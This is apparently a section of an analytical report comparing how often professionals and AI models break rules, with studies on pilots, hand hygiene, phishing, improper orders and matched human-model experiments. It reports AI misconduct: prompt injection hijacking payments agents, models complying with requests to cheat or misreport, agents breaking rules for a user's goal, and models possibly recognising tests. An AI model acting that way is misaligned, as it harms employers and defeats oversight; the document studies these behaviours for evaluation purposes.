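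Results also varied greatly between hospitals. Kappa for borderline personality disorder was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston. The labels for kappa values are also disputed. Before the results came out, *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (Spitzer, Williams and Endicott, 2012) objected to accepting values considered unreliable in other fields of medicine, and cited a study of children's skin lesions that described kappas of 0.39 to 0.43 as "poor". In the DSM-5 trials, a kappa of 0.40 was classed as "good".

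High agreement would not have shown that the diagnoses were right. According to the trials' own report, clinicians could agree reliably on who has a fever without having identified a disease.

### Premiums, sentences and conference papers

Some professional judgments are amounts, so researchers can directly measure how much experts disagree. *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes an insurance company whose underwriters independently priced the same cases. Executives expected two underwriters' premiums to differ by about 10% of their average. The median difference was 55%, as when one underwriter charges $9,500 and another $16,700.

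The book also recounts a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges sentenced the same 16 hypothetical defendants. The judges agreed unanimously on prison in only three cases. In one case, the average sentence was 8.5 years and the longest was life. The judges worked from written descriptions, without a trial or lawyers' arguments, and federal sentencing guidelines came later, so these figures do not describe courts today.

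Computer scientists have run similar tests on NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014, program chairs Cortes and Lawrence sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43 (26%), which gives a kappa of about 0.33. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

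Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference, which was more than five times as large. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%), compared with the 35.1% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. Kappa was about 0.34, so the consistency of the process had not noticeably changed. The 882 include 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, which count as agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

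Stricter selection made the results more arbitrary. Across all the pairs, one set of committees chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Ethics flags were also inconsistent. The two sets of committees flagged 23 and 22 papers for possible ethical problems, with three in common. They agreed on 95.6% of the papers, but kappa was about 0.11, slightly lower than for the violations in the office tasks. People, too, find it hard to agree on rare problems when nobody has said exactly what to look for.

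Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for how generous each reviewer was, about half of the variation in reviewers' scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. They also found no significant correlation between the accepted papers' scores and their citation counts seven years later. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and the comparison leaves out the weakest papers, which the committees had rejected. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations.

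Cortes and Lawrence say disagreement can be useful because it prevents the same kind of good paper from being rejected every time. A company that replaced many inconsistent underwriters or reviewers with one AI model would remove the inconsistency, but any mistake the model made would affect everyone.

### The highest score a model can expect

When testers use an expert's answers as the answer key, the expert's mistakes limit how well a model can score. If testers have no independent way to check the answers, they cannot identify these mistakes, but they can estimate how common the mistakes are from how often two experts agree.

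Suppose two clerks independently decide whether each of 1,000 doubtful invoices is forged, and each is right with probability *a*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = *a*² + (1 − *a*)².

Solving for *a*, and assuming that the clerks are right more often than not, gives

*a* = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

If they agree on 75% of the invoices, then *a* = (1 + √0.5) / 2 ≈ 0.854. Both clerks are right on about 729 invoices, both are wrong on about 21, and they disagree on 250. A model that judges every invoice correctly matches a clerk only when the clerk is right, so it scores about 85% when measured against one clerk's judgments.

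| Agreement between two raters | Accuracy of each rater | Score of an equally accurate model | Score of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 60% | 72% |
| 75% | 85% | 75% | 85% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% | 95% |

A model that is only as accurate as the clerks, and makes its mistakes independently of them, scores 75%. A perfect model scores about 85%, so the whole range from human performance to perfection covers about ten percentage points. Interpreting a score of 85% as a 15% failure rate counts the clerks' errors as the model's.

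Agreement of around 75% is common. *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm* tests a system for scoring lung tumour samples, and reports that three pathologists agreed in 75% of pairwise comparisons. With three or four possible answers instead of two, 75% agreement corresponds to an accuracy of about 86%, provided that wrong answers are spread evenly among the options.

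The calculation assumes that there is a right answer, which is doubtful when the question is how long a prison sentence should be. It also assumes that the raters are equally accurate. If one clerk is always right and the other is right 75% of the time, they still agree on 75% of invoices, but a perfect model scores 100% against the first and 75% against the second.

The least realistic assumption is that the clerks' errors are independent. Both will often get the same invoices wrong because some invoices are harder. Suppose that half are so easy that both clerks always get them right and half are so hard that both guess. They agree on all of the easy ones and half of the hard ones, which is again 75%. But each clerk is right only 75% of the time, so a perfect model also scores 75%, the same as a third clerk.

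Shared training can have the same effect. When the clerks disagree about an invoice, one of them is wrong, so 250 disagreements mean an average of 125 errors each. Every invoice that both get wrong adds an error to each clerk's total without reducing their agreement. If their manager taught them to trust a certain kind of scanned signature, and both pass the same 100 forgeries as a result, each makes 225 errors on average. Measured against a clerk's decisions, a perfect model would then score 77.5% on average. A model that learned the same mistaken rule from the clerks' past decisions, but made no other errors, would score 87.5%, even though it would miss all 100 forgeries.

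If two raters agree on a share *A* of yes-or-no cases, their average accuracy cannot exceed (1 + *A*) / 2, however their errors are related. For 75% agreement, the maximum is 87.5%. Agreement does not set an equally useful minimum, because raters who make many of the same mistakes can agree often and still be wrong often.

Testers can raise the limit by taking a majority vote among several raters. If three clerks are each right 85.4% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But a majority vote does not correct mistakes that most of the raters share, which may be why the committee of three models missed four of the five violations that people found in the office tasks.

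A tester whose answer key comes from only one expert should therefore have a second expert answer the same cases, and score those answers the same way as the model's. If the second expert gets 75% and the model gets 80%, the model agrees with the first expert more than a colleague does. To find out whether the model is also more accurate, the tester needs some cases where the truth is known independently, such as invoices that the company forged itself.

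## How often professionals follow rules and resist deception

Observers have counted how often pilots, nurses and doctors break some of the explicit rules they work under. Unlike error rates for diagnoses and fingerprints, these counts measure compliance, so they can supply values for *h*. For two well-studied rules, one for pilots and one for hospital staff, the published values mostly range from about 20% to 97%.

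### Unstable approaches

Airlines require a landing approach to be stable by a certain height, often 1,000 feet above the ground. The aircraft must be on the correct path, at the correct speed and rate of descent, with its wheels and flaps set for landing. If it is not, the crew must go around, which means climbing away and trying the approach again. This rule is unusually easy to study because flight recorders show whether crews went around.

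According to the Flight Safety Foundation's press release *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4% of approaches are unstable, and crews go around from only about 3% of those. Crews therefore deviate from the go-around rule in about 97% of unstable approaches, or about 3.9% of all approaches. The 97% is higher than the average violation rate of any model in *Unfinished-Bench*, but the rules and stakes are so different that this is weak evidence about whether pilots or models are easier to control.

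Newer figures are almost the same. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around (ALG) Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team (JSAIT)* (2022), a report by US airlines, manufacturers and regulators, used data from 2015 to 2018 and found that 97% of approaches were stable. Crews went around from 3% of the unstable ones and from 16% of the worst, which the report called "egregious". In August 2026, AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) still put compliance at 3% to 5%. That month, the UK Civil Aviation Authority warned in *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) that the number of landings from unstable approaches was increasing.

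Some airlines do much better. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), the study that the press release announced, reports that a couple of airlines said off the record that their compliance was close to 100%. Outsiders can't check this, but the Commercial Aviation Safety Team also found large differences between carriers. A pilot baseline for noncompliance could therefore be close to 97% or close to zero, depending on the employer.

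The rate also depends on what counts as unstable. Blajev and Curtis explain that most airlines require a go-around when an approach misses a single criterion, but a US government program that collects flight data counts an approach as unstable only when it misses more than two. Figures based on the program's definition therefore leave out many small breaches. Crews went around more often from the worst approaches, so they probably comply even less often when the breach is small.

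### Why pilots land anyway

To find out why crews continue, Blajev and Curtis had 2,340 pilots describe an unstable approach they had flown. Some pilots had both gone around and landed from unstable approaches in the previous five years. The researchers randomly told these pilots which kind of event to describe, so that differences between the answers would reflect the situation and not the type of pilot. The average scores, on a six-point scale where higher means more agreement, included these:

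| | Pilots describing a go-around | Pilots describing a landing |
|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| I agree with my company's policy | 4.29 | 4.24 |
| My company would have supported a go-around | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| We made the right decision | 5.74 | 3.51 |
| We should not have made the decision we did | 1.43 | 4.15 |

Most of the pilots who landed thought they could handle the situation. Someone in the cockpit had urged a go-around for 13% of them, compared with 56% of those who went around. They said pressure from the company had little influence, rating it 1.25 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.81 for pressure from other pilots.

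Many of them also found the criteria unrealistic. When the researchers asked for their own limits, the pilots said that an aircraft should be on the right path by about 800 feet, but that they could correct its speed and rate of descent until about 500 feet. A pilot writing in Aviation Week's *Three Steps to Stabilized Approaches, Part 2* also reports that most pilots do not find the criteria credible. The official guidance gives them some reason for doubt, because the Flight Safety Foundation's recommendations required a stable approach by 500 feet in clear weather but allowed pilots who were circling to reach the runway to level their wings as late as 300 feet.

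Still, the two groups in the table agreed with their company's policy to almost the same extent, so disagreement with the rule does not explain why a pilot broke it on one day and followed it on another. Blajev and Curtis suggest that pilots who call the criteria unrealistic may partly be rationalizing. The pilots were describing events from about three years earlier on average, so they had plenty of time to come up with justifications.

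Enforcement was also weak, as fewer than half of the pilots who landed believed that their company reprimanded crews for doing so. Managers seemed uninterested, since only 164 of the 880 visitors to a separate survey for managers completed it, though the others may have been busy.

Pilots also learn from experience that breaking the rule usually has no bad consequences, which is why the UK Civil Aviation Authority calls continuing an unstable approach "insidious". By its figures, doing so makes an adverse event 80 to 100 times more likely. The most common are hard touchdowns, late touchdowns and tail strikes. But going around also has risks. In the survey by Blajev and Curtis, crews reported a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits, in one in ten go-arounds.

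Aviation Week describes a landing accident in 2000 in which neither pilot considered going around. Air traffic controllers had kept the Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 high and fast until late in its approach to Burbank, California. The first officer heard automatic warnings to pull up but believed the captain was correcting the problem. The pilots touched down at 182 knots, far along the runway, and the accident destroyed the aircraft, though everyone on board survived.

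### Hand hygiene

The World Health Organization lists five moments when health workers should clean their hands: before touching a patient, before a sterile procedure, after possible contact with body fluids, after touching a patient, and after touching the patient's surroundings. Each is an opportunity in the sense used here, and an observer can use a form to count the ones staff miss.

Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Hand hygiene compliance among healthcare workers*, report that staff at Beijing Hospital followed hand hygiene rules at 74.9% of 9,767 opportunities. The paper's tables do not quite support this figure. The breakdown by job gives 75% but covers only 9,367 opportunities, while the breakdown by hand hygiene moment covers all 9,767 and gives about 68%. No type of ward had a rate above 71.1%. Staff therefore probably failed to comply at between 25% and 32% of opportunities.

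Nurses followed hand-hygiene rules 81.6% of the time, physicians 72.6%, and cleaners and caregivers 39.3%. Staff cleaned their hands 85% of the time after contact with blood or body fluids, but only 50% before touching a patient. This difference matters a great deal to patients, but an overall compliance rate doesn't show it. Li and colleagues connect it with earlier findings that health workers often put their own protection ahead of their patients'.

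Other hospitals do far worse. Castro, Argarañá and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of infection control measures informed by a modified Blue-Carba test*, observed staff on the general wards of an Argentine hospital that was trying to stop the spread of drug-resistant bacteria. Staff cleaned their hands at 103 of 405 opportunities (25.4%). Before touching a patient, they did so only 15.3% of the time. The national average for such wards was 56.2%. At this hospital physicians did slightly better than nurses, whereas in Beijing nurses did better.

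These rates measure whether staff cleaned their hands, not how well they did it. Observers judged the technique correct in 81.4% of cases in Beijing and 46.6% in Argentina. A test of an AI agent would have the same gap if it checked only whether the agent called the right approval tool, and not what the agent entered.

The reasons staff in Beijing gave partly resemble the pilots'. A caregiver told Li and colleagues that nobody noticed whether they washed their hands, and 57% of the 275 staff who answered a questionnaire reported a lack of supervision and feedback. Unlike the pilots, many also lacked training, especially the cleaners and caregivers. After six months of training, reminders, monthly feedback and closer supervision, compliance rose to 85.4%. There was no comparison group, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed, but human deviation rates can clearly change within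 months.

### When someone is watching

Staff in the Beijing study knew that observers might check on them, but not when. People often behave differently when they know they might be checked, as some of the firearms examiners did when they recognized a test. Studies of hand hygiene provide much better evidence of the size of this effect.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation*, had open and covert observers record hand hygiene at a hospital in Taiwan. The 38 open observers were mostly nurses, and the 93 covert observers were mostly medical students on rotation, who memorized what they saw in a short code and wrote it down later. Both groups had the same training. The researchers then matched each openly observed hand hygiene opportunity with a covertly observed one from the same department, occupation, type of location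 and shift, which produced 3,047 pairs.

| | Compliance, open observation | Compliance, covert observation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 84.2% | 54.2% | 30.0 |
| Physicians | 67.9% | 57.4% | 10.5 |
| Intensive care units | 80.6% | 69.2% | 11.4 |
| Wards | 78.1% | 50.3% | 27.8 |
| Outpatient clinics | 64.7% | 24.1% | 40.6 |
| All pairs | 78.2% | 54.6% | 23.6 |

The deviation rate was about 22% when staff could see the observer and 45% when they could not. Nurses seemed much more compliant than physicians under open observation, but slightly less compliant under covert observation. Some of the difference may come from the observers, since nurses may have judged other nurses leniently and students may have missed or misremembered some actions, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points.

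In a smaller study, *Impact of Direct Observation on Hand Hygiene Compliance*, Kuroda, Sawai and colleagues (2024) recorded 15.6% compliance at a Japanese dental hospital under covert observation and 36.0% under open observation. Staff took an online hand hygiene course between the two observation periods, so the increase cannot be due to observation alone. The hospital's use of hand sanitizer per patient did not rise, which suggests that staff changed their behavior mainly while someone was watching. Both rates are probably too low, because observers counted only alcohol rub and dental staff often use soap and water.

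Cameras and sensors also record lower hand hygiene compliance than open observers do. In the intensive care unit described in *The long-term impact of immediate verbal feedback of hand hygiene compliance*, covert observers using closed-circuit television recorded compliance in 148 of 357 opportunities (41%) in 2017, while open observers recorded about 64% in 2018 and 2019. The figures come from different years and may cover a different mix of opportunities. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* cites a study in which adherence was three times as high under direct observation as in an automated system's records. US guidance from 2022, *Strategies to prevent healthcare-associated infections through hand hygiene*, therefore advises hospitals not to use open observation to measure adherence during routine care.

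A company that wants to compare an AI agent with its staff on an ordinary day needs the covert figure for staff. The agent's figure should also come from ordinary work, because a model may recognize a test. Comparing that figure with one from an announced staff audit would probably favor the staff.

### Slips, shortcuts and justified departures

Deviation rates usually combine slips, deliberate shortcuts and justified departures. A slip is a failure to do what one intended, such as forgetting to clean one's hands after an interruption. A deliberate shortcut is breaking a rule because following it is inconvenient or seems unnecessary. A justified departure is breaking a rule because following it would do more harm in that case.

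The rules for pilots define the last category fairly precisely. The UK Civil Aviation Authority accepts that a captain may land from an unstable approach, but only when a specific, identifiable hazard makes going around the greater risk. Such a hazard could be another aircraft in an unusual position or a fault in the captain's own aircraft. Schedule pressure, unease about flying the go-around and, in most cases, busy airspace don't justify landing.

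Nobody knows how many of the 97% would pass this test. Many of these landings were at least conscious decisions. The researchers randomly chose some pilots to describe one, and 46% of those pilots said the crew had discussed going around. The pilots' regret suggests they would not defend most of these decisions.

In Taiwan, the deviation rate for hand hygiene was about half as high when staff could see the observer as when observation was covert. This is a rough clue that staff could avoid about half of the failures when they had a reason to try. Those failures probably include both shortcuts and slips, because people also pay more attention when they know someone is watching.

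Deliberate shortcuts should count most heavily against controllability, because the agent understood the instruction and did something else. Slips should also count, since the employer did not get what it asked for, but they need a different remedy. A checklist or a dispenser beside the bed can prevent them, while threatening punishment may do little. Safety engineers estimate the probability of such slips at each step of a task, which they call the human error probability.

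Justified departures from a rule should not count as violations, as long as the agent is not the only judge of what is justified. Otherwise, the agent could excuse any shortcut. The employer can say in advance which hazards justify a departure and review each case afterwards, as the aviation regulator expects airlines to do.

AI agents deviate in similar ways. GPT-5.5's failures in long conversations look like slips, because a reminder nearly eliminated them. The agents in *Unfinished-Bench* that cited the user's goal as a reason to break a rule were taking shortcuts. Under the aviation regulator's standard, a user's wish to get the task finished would not excuse a shortcut, just as a late departure does not.

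Comparisons between people and models should apply the same standard to both. If testers excuse a captain's departures as professional judgment but count every departure by a model, they bias the comparison against the model. A change in the rule can also lower the deviation rate without any change in behavior. Blajev and Curtis discuss a rule that an aircraft must touch down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. They suggest that a company could allow ten seconds on a long, dry runway if the crew agrees to this beforehand. A touchdown at nine seconds would then comply, though it would have violated the old rule.

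### Phishing

In the cases so far, the professionals knew the facts and nobody was trying to mislead them. Phishing emails test whether people still act safely when someone is trying to deceive them. These emails impersonate a trusted sender to get the reader to open a harmful link or give away a password.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analyzed a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. For eight months in 2023, the hospital system's security team sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month, using ten different emails across the trial. An employee failed by clicking the link. The trial randomly assigned employees to five groups. After clicking, employees in the control group saw an ordinary error page, and those in the other four groups saw some form of training.

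The failure rate depended mainly on the email. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked a link about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked one about a change to the vacation policy. The average across all ten emails, weighted by the number of recipients, was 12.7%. A security department could therefore greatly change its reported failure rate by choosing an easier or harder email.

In the first month, 9.7% of employees clicked. By the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once, though only 9.8% had done so three or more times. If every employee had had the same 12.7% chance of clicking each email, about 64% would have clicked at least once. The actual 56% is not much lower, so the failures did not come only from a small group of careless people, and someone who had resisted seven emails could still fall for the eighth.

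Training helped very little. The control group's failure rate averaged about 13.8% across the ten emails, and the trained groups' rate was on average 1.7 percentage points lower, a reduction of roughly an eighth. Employees who had recently taken the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

One reason is that employees saw the training page only after clicking, and more than half of visits ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click later. But people who finish the training may be more careful to begin with, so Ho and colleagues do not conclude that making everyone finish it would have the same effect.

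The trial tested ordinary staff during ordinary work, which makes it a better guide than a laboratory experiment. But the security team let the emails bypass the hospital's filters, which would have stopped some real attacks. The rates also count employees who never read an email as having resisted it.

### Prompt injection

The closest equivalent for AI agents is prompt injection. A payments agent has to read invoices to do its job, and it may mistake a sentence hidden in one of them for an instruction from its employer.

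When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published the model's results on a benchmark of strong prompt injection attacks. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attempt succeeded 33.6% of the time when the attacker could make ten, and 63.0% of the time when the attacker could make 100. Competing models did worse. These results are a year old, and newer models may well be more resistant.

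The model's 4.7% and the hospital staff's 12.7% in the phishing trial measure different things, so the lower rate doesn't show that the model is harder to deceive. A click is usually the first step of an attack. The employee may still notice that the website looks wrong, refuse to enter a password or report the email, and the company may block the login. An agent that carries out an attacker's instruction may already have sent the money or the confidential file, so one hijacked action can do as much damage as a long series of human mistakes.

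A person's click can also do more harm than a hijacked agent, since some clicks install harmful software immediately and a hijacked agent may have no access to anything valuable. An agent may also open a suspicious link as a normal part of checking an email, so counting that as a failure would make the agent look worse than it is.

The attacks differ in strength too. The hospital sent one email a month and did not adapt it for employees who had resisted the last one. Attackers can test many versions of a prompt injection against a model with little effort, then use the best one on every company that runs the same model. An employee who receives 100 fraudulent emails in an afternoon will probably become suspicious, but an agent that starts each task fresh may have no memory of the earlier attempts.

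For a fairer comparison, testers would give the payments clerk and the agent the same fraudulent invoice and count the completed payments each made to the fraudster. They would also have to report how many attempts the fraudster could make.

OpenAI now treats prompt injection as a problem of managing social engineering (manipulating people into breaking security rules). Companies do not expect to train every employee to detect every fraud, so they also limit what a deceived employee can do, for example by requiring a second signature for large payments. A similar limit on an AI agent reduces the harm from a successful attack, even if the agent remains just as easy to deceive.

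### Improper orders

Some deceptions work because people are obedient. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships*. A stranger calling himself Dr. Smith phoned 22 nurses on hospital wards and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug whose label gave a maximum daily dose of 10. The pills were harmless, but the nurses did not know that. Hospital policy did not allow such orders by phone, and the drug was not on the ward's approved list. Twenty-one of the 22 set out to give it before an observer stopped them.

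The researchers also described the situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, and 31 said they would not give the drug. Asking professionals how they would respond to an improper order is evidently a poor way to establish a human baseline.

These nurses would have scored 95% on obedience to the doctor but 5% on compliance with the hospital's rules. The deviation rate avoids this contradiction by counting only valid instructions. A doctor's order that the hospital prohibits is not valid, so the nurses' deviation rate was 95%.

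Eleven years later, Rank and Jacobson reported a very different result in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*. They again had a doctor phone in an order for an overdose, but the drug was Valium, which the nurses knew, the caller used the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff, and the nurses could talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose.

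The samples are small, but chance cannot explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 77% to nearly 100% for the first experiment and 1% to 35% for the second. The cause is harder to identify, because Rank and Jacobson changed several conditions at once and nurses may have become more willing to question doctors between the two experiments. Knowing the drug and being able to ask a colleague are both plausible explanations. If they are correct, an AI agent that can look up the relevant limit and contact a second person should also be harder to misuse than one working alone.

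The nurses who refused did what their hospital wanted, so full obedience cannot be the aim of steering people or AI agents. If a finance director tells a payments agent to release an invoice with one signature, and company policy requires two and doesn't let the director waive the second, the agent should refuse. It should still comply when the director asks it to release an invoice with two valid signatures, so a test needs both kinds of request.

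## Experiments that give people and models the same instructions

Pilots and nurses do different work from the agents in *Unfinished-Bench*, so their deviation rates can't show whether models deviate more often on the same task. That requires giving people and models the same task and instructions, and scoring both the same way. Such a matched experiment tests the third and fourth premises together, because researchers define what counts as a failure before comparing *m* with *h*. Matched experiments on rule-breaking are hard to find, and most of those described here recruited members of the public, not professionals.

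### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

*Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023), an early matched experiment, tested people as well as models after earlier work had relied on a mistaken assumption about people. In that work, two researchers found that models did about equally well on a language task whether the instructions were sensible, irrelevant or misleading. They took this as a sign that models do not use instructions the way people do, because they assumed people would do worse with bad instructions.

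Participants read a passage and a separate sentence, then answered yes or no. The underlying task was to judge whether the passage implied the sentence. Irrelevant instructions were stray remarks, for example about boiling bonito flakes. Misleading instructions asked a different question, such as whether the passage and the sentence shared many words, and the researchers paired them with examples where the two questions had opposite answers. In one example, the passage explained that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female a doe, and the sentence was "A female rabbit is called a buck". The two share many words, but the passage does not imply the sentence, so a participant who answered "yes" had answered the question about words.

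When the instruction was irrelevant, people still did the underlying task, much as the models did. With a complaint about Middle English grammar as the instruction, people were right 79% of the time and four models were right between 67% and 83% of the time, so the assumption about people was wrong. When the instruction was misleading, people answered the question they were asked, while the older models tended to keep judging implication. GPT-4 came closer to the human pattern, but its results varied widely between instructions.

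In a small pilot with students, Webson and colleagues also gave feedback that contradicted the instruction. One student, whose instruction asked about paraphrases, inferred from the feedback that the real question was about implication and began answering that instead. So people sometimes let feedback override a written instruction, as when an employer's corrections override the manual. The models in this experiment are long out of date, but researchers still need to measure people's behavior instead of guessing it.

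### Choosing pictures under copyright law

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, July 2026) is a closer test of rule-following. It asked people and 11 models to choose one picture for a commercial purpose. The three tasks were a banner for a hiking website, a design for T-shirts and caps, and the cover slide of an investor presentation.

People and models chose from the same 200 photographs. Half were public-domain pictures from the US National Park Service, and half were copyrighted pictures from DepositPhotos, a commercial library. The researchers paired pictures of similar content and quality and left out any with watermarks, so that participants could not tell by looks alone which were copyrighted. A model could find the copyright notice by opening a picture's metadata (the information stored with the file), and a person could find it by clicking on the picture. Choosing a copyrighted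 picture counted as a violation. Every task could be completed with public-domain pictures, so nobody had to break the rule to finish, unlike in *Unfinished-Bench*.

The instructions came in four versions:

- The neutral version did not mention copyright.
- The second asked for a picture that the user could use consistently with US copyright law.
- The third said that the job was urgent.
- The fourth said that the job was urgent and that there was no need to worry about whether the user had the right to use the picture.

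The researchers recruited 176 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid participants. Participants had to be fluent in English but did not have to be designers or lawyers, and they received no legal training. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one version of the instructions. They told participants the study was about design decisions, so that only the instructions would make people think about the law. Each model did each task 240 times under each version.

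The violation rates, averaged over the three tasks, were as follows.

| | Neutral | Respect copyright | Urgent | Urgent, don't worry about copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36.3% | 2.2% | 35.8% | 47.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.3% | 10.8% | 40.4% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.6% | 10.0% | 41.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.4% | 13.3% | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout (open) | 50.0% | 24.6% | 54.2% | 65.7% |

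Since half of the pictures were under copyright, someone who ignored copyright would choose a copyrighted one about 50% of the time. The neutral rates are not far below that, so most people and most models seem to have paid little attention to copyright until someone mentioned it. Hui and colleagues examined 100 of the models' violations. In about 45, the agent never opened the metadata. In about 25, it opened the metadata and chose a copyrighted picture anyway, sometimes because it assumed that the user already had the rights to everything in the folder. That assumption is fairly reasonable, and some of the human participants may have made it too.

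### What each instruction changed

The fourth version was also urgent, so the fairest way to isolate the effect of "don't worry" is to compare it with the third. The changes in the violation rate, in percentage points, are these:

| | Respect copyright (compared with neutral) | Urgent (compared with neutral) | Don't worry (compared with urgent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −34.1 | −0.5 | +11.8 |
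| Claude Opus 4.5 | −27.5 | +2.1 | −19.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −29.6 | +2.1 | −18.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −27.1 | +2.5 | −17.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −25.4 | +4.2 | +11.5 |

Under the neutral instructions, people and Claude Opus 4.5 were two percentage points apart, so a tester who used only those instructions would have called them equally reliable. When the instructions mentioned copyright, people's rate of breaking the rule fell to 0% on two tasks and 6.6% on the third, but the seven closed models still broke it in about 10% to 18% of runs, depending on the model and task. This is the only version in which the user asked for compliance, so it gives the clearest values of *h* and *m*. By these figures, Claude Opus 4.5 deviated about five times as often as people did, so the claim that models are harder to control is correct for this task.

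The human rate is a rough estimate. The published percentages fit groups of about 15 people for each task and version (46.7%, for example, is seven out of 15), or about 45 people for each version, so the 2.2% is probably one person. The 95% confidence interval for one violation among 45 people runs from almost zero to about 12%, which includes the rates for Claude and Gemini. If people's true rate were the same as Claude's, a group of 45 would contain at most one violation about 4% of the time. The difference is therefore probably real, but it could be much smaller than fivefold.

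People's response to "don't worry" is even less certain. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the 11.8-point rise extends from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 33, so the instruction may have had no effect. The rise could not have been much larger anyway, because people already chose copyrighted pictures 36% of the time and would have reached only 50% by choosing blindly. The difference between people and the closed models is much clearer. Given the same permission to ignore copyright, people chose copyrighted pictures about twice as often as Claude and GPT-5.2 did.

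Permission to ignore copyright made every closed model more careful. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright, even a dismissive one, may prompt a model to check. If so, the models are reacting to a word, and the good result is partly luck. Hui and colleagues also suggest that safety training may lead closed models to resist users who want to ignore the law. In that case, the models are behaving roughly like the nurses who refused an overdose order. An instruction that mentioned copyright innocently, for instance by saying that the website was about the history of copyright, could help to tell these explanations apart. If violations fell just as much with that instruction, the word alone would be enough to explain the drop.

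Choosing a free picture does not disobey the fourth version, since the user still gets a suitable picture. But the results show why an employer needs an agent that responds strongly to the company's rule and weakly to people who have no authority to waive it, rather than the agent that responds most to any instruction. If the payments clerk is as responsive as these participants appear to have been, the clerk will follow the two-signature rule almost perfectly after a reminder, but will also relax when a director says not to worry about it. Llama 4 Scout responded in the same two directions, though its behavior was worse to begin with.

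### Requests to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested what happens when the instruction is improper. They had 390 people write instructions for an agent that would report ten die rolls for them. For each roll, the writer earned the reported number in cents, so inflating the rolls paid more. Some writers asked for honest reports, while others wanted a six every time.

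The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 other people and to GPT-4, and later tested three more models. The human agents did not know whether the writer had meant the instructions for a person or a machine. They could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted, so they lost money if they refused an instruction to cheat. In a second experiment, agents reported someone's earnings, 35% of which would go to the Red Cross as a tax. Full cheating meant declaring no income.

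People and models almost always obeyed requests for honesty. When the writer of the instructions wanted full cheating, people complied about 25% to 40% of the time, while the models complied about 60% of the time in the tax experiment and 95% in the dice experiment. The models were more obedient than people, which made their behavior worse. The deviation rates of people and models differed little, because the measure covers only valid instructions and a request to cheat is not one.

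This is almost the reverse of the copyright result, in which the closed models were the ones that resisted permission to break a rule. The models' age may explain some of the difference. Köbis and colleagues used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may refuse more often. The requests also differed, since one was to report false numbers and the other was not to worry. The people in the experiment may also be less honest in a workplace. They risked at most 50 cents and would never meet the person who wrote the instructions. In Hofling's experiment, by contrast, nearly all the nurses were ready to obey an improper order from a supposed doctor.

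The researchers also added rules against cheating to the models' instructions. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting the dice, placed at the end of the user's request. When the same ban was in the system prompt, where a company normally puts its standing rules, full cheating was still the most common response from three of the four models. This resembles the case of a payments agent whose user asks it to ignore the two-signature rule. Only the models received these bans, so nobody knows how many of the human participants would have cheated despite one.

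### Experiments with professionals

Of these experiments, *HireWatch* is the closest to the original claim about trained staff. Half of the models did worse than human-resources professionals who had read the same memo.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o the same simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The materials varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions. The judges were more easily swayed by legally irrelevant factors, according to an article quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*.

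If the rule is to follow precedent, the model followed it better than the judges did. But according to the same article, the judges' behavior could be either a failing or a kind of wisdom. In the terms used for pilots, it could be a shortcut or a justified departure, and the experiment cannot show which. The experiment also involved only one case and one model, so it provides little evidence about judges in general.

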